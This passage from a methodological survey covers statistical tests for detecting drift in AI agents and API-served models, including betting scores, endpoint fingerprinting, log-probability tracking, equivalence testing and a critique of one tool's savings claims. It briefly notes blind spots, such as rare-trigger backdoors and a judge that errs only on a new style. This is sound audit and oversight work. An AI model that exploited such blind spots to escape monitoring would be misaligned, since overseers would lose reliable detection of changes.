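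The tolerance greatly reduces the test's power. Suppose the record is yes-or-no, ε is 0.05, and the two versions' results are independent. If misbehaviour rises from 20% to 30%, the best possible bet gains about 1.3% per prompt, but the tolerance removes about 5%, so the score shrinks and the test will almost never raise an alarm. Misbehaviour would have to reach about 41% for the score to grow reliably. Richter and colleagues' proof that the test eventually detects a change assumes that some network can make the score grow, and here none can. Their guarantee against false alarms still holds.

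They acknowledge that the test isn't designed for narrow changes such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. It also can't set a separate tolerance for each behaviour. For that, they suggest running parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate equally among the tests.

### Detecting that a served model has changed

Many teams use a model through a provider's API, so the provider can replace or reconfigure it without telling them. Two recent systems detect such changes cheaply, but they can't determine whether behaviour got worse or why.

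*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts every few hours. It converts the answers into vectors, measures how far their distribution is from that of a baseline sample, and accumulates the evidence in a sequential test. In trials on five kinds of change, it detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed model at the next measurement, but took 18 measurements to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

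In live monitoring of one open model, nearly every measurement of one provider triggered an alarm, while measurements of the model's own developer triggered none. Another provider confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a hardware switch after a machine failed. All comparisons share one baseline sample, so an unrepresentative baseline distorts every comparison until the system replaces it. After each alarm, the system adopts the latest sample as its new baseline, so an audit should also keep the original one to track the total change.

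*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs even less data. It sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the probabilities that the API reports for the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over repeated requests and checks whether the averages have moved by more than chance would explain. On 290 altered versions of five small models, it could detect changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. Its overall accuracy wasn't clearly better than that of the $332 alternative, a short algebra test. Its main limitation is that only 23% of the reachable API endpoints on one large gateway returned these probabilities.

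They then monitored 189 endpoints hourly for over four months, equivalent to tracking one endpoint for about 43 years. Testing at the 5% level every hour would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They instead flagged a change only if the measured shift was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This left 37 suspected changes, none of which any provider confirmed. In one case, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

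For a repeated audit, such an alarm is a reason to rerun the behavioural scenarios. A similar alarm is just as useful for the judge, which is often accessed through an API too. *Who Drifted* (2026) combines a betting score for the product with another for the judge. The second tracks how far the judge's scores are from human labels on a frozen set of items. Changes in the product can't affect those items, so a growing gap suggests that the judge has changed. This check would still miss a judge that makes errors only on the agent's new style.

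### Checking a claim of large savings

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents software for retesting agents after a change and claims savings of 78% to 100% with the same statistical guarantees. The 78% comes from a sequential test that stopped after an average of 22 trials instead of a fixed 100. But every agent in the experiment passed every trial, so there was no decline to detect, and a sequential test stops early on such one-sided data. For a required pass rate of 90% and a possible fall to 80%, Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 trials, whether or not the agent has got worse. That is roughly half of what a fixed test needs.

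The 100% figure comes from reusing stored records and running no new trials. Bhardwaj also proves that this can't work for a new version, which has no stored records yet, so only the old version's half of the comparison can be reused.

The paper also reports 86% power for a test on "behavioural fingerprints", such as patterns of tool use and output length, compared with 0% for pass-or-fail results. Bhardwaj doesn't describe any change to the agents in this experiment, and leaves tests with deliberately introduced faults to a later version. Without a known change, readers can't tell whether the 86% is a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

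### Showing that an agent hasn't drifted

Bhardwaj's software passes a new version if the difference from the old one isn't significant and the test had enough power. This is safer than ignoring power, but it doesn't show stability, because data compatible with no change may be equally compatible with a serious one. With the error rates he uses and a smallest important rise of 5 points, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. An observed rise of 2.8 points would then pass, although its 90% confidence interval would run from 0 to 5.6 points and so include rises larger than 5.

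An equivalence test assumes that performance has changed by at least a set margin unless the data show otherwise. The team sets this margin at the smallest change that would alter its decision. It then runs a one-sided test in each direction at the 5% level, with a cut-off of 1.645 standard errors. In the invented audit, the standard error for 100 scenarios is 2 points, so with a margin of 5 points the observed difference must be within 5 − 1.645 × 2, or 1.7 points, of zero. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −5 and +5 points.

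An unchanged agent would pass this test only 61% of the time in the invented audit. Using seven episodes per scenario at each checkpoint, instead of five, would raise that to about 80%. With five episodes, an unchanged agent would pass at all ten later checkpoints only about 3% of the time. For claims about the process, three lineages per arm are too few. Their standard error of 3.5 points, multiplied by 1.645, exceeds the margin, so even an observed difference of zero would fail the test.

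A team that worries only about increases can drop the lower limit and accept any observed change below +1.7 points. An unchanged agent will pass this test 80% of the time. The team should still investigate a large fall, because it may mean the agent has stopped working.

Together, the test for a change and the equivalence test give three possible verdicts. For one comparison planned in advance, with the same standard error and margin, they are:

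| Verdict | Observed change | Probability if nothing changed | If the true rise is 2.5 points | If the true rise is 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | More than 3.9 points from zero | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| No drift beyond the margin | Within 1.7 points of zero | 61% | 33% | 5% |
| Undecided | Anything in between | 34% | 43% | 24% |

If the team applies Holm's correction to ten checkpoints, the largest change must exceed 5.6 points to count as drift, so more results are undecided. In a much larger audit, a change can be statistically significant and still lie inside the margin. The accurate verdict is then "no drift beyond the margin", reported with the size of the change. An undecided result needs more episodes, run under a stopping rule the team chose before seeing the first batch.
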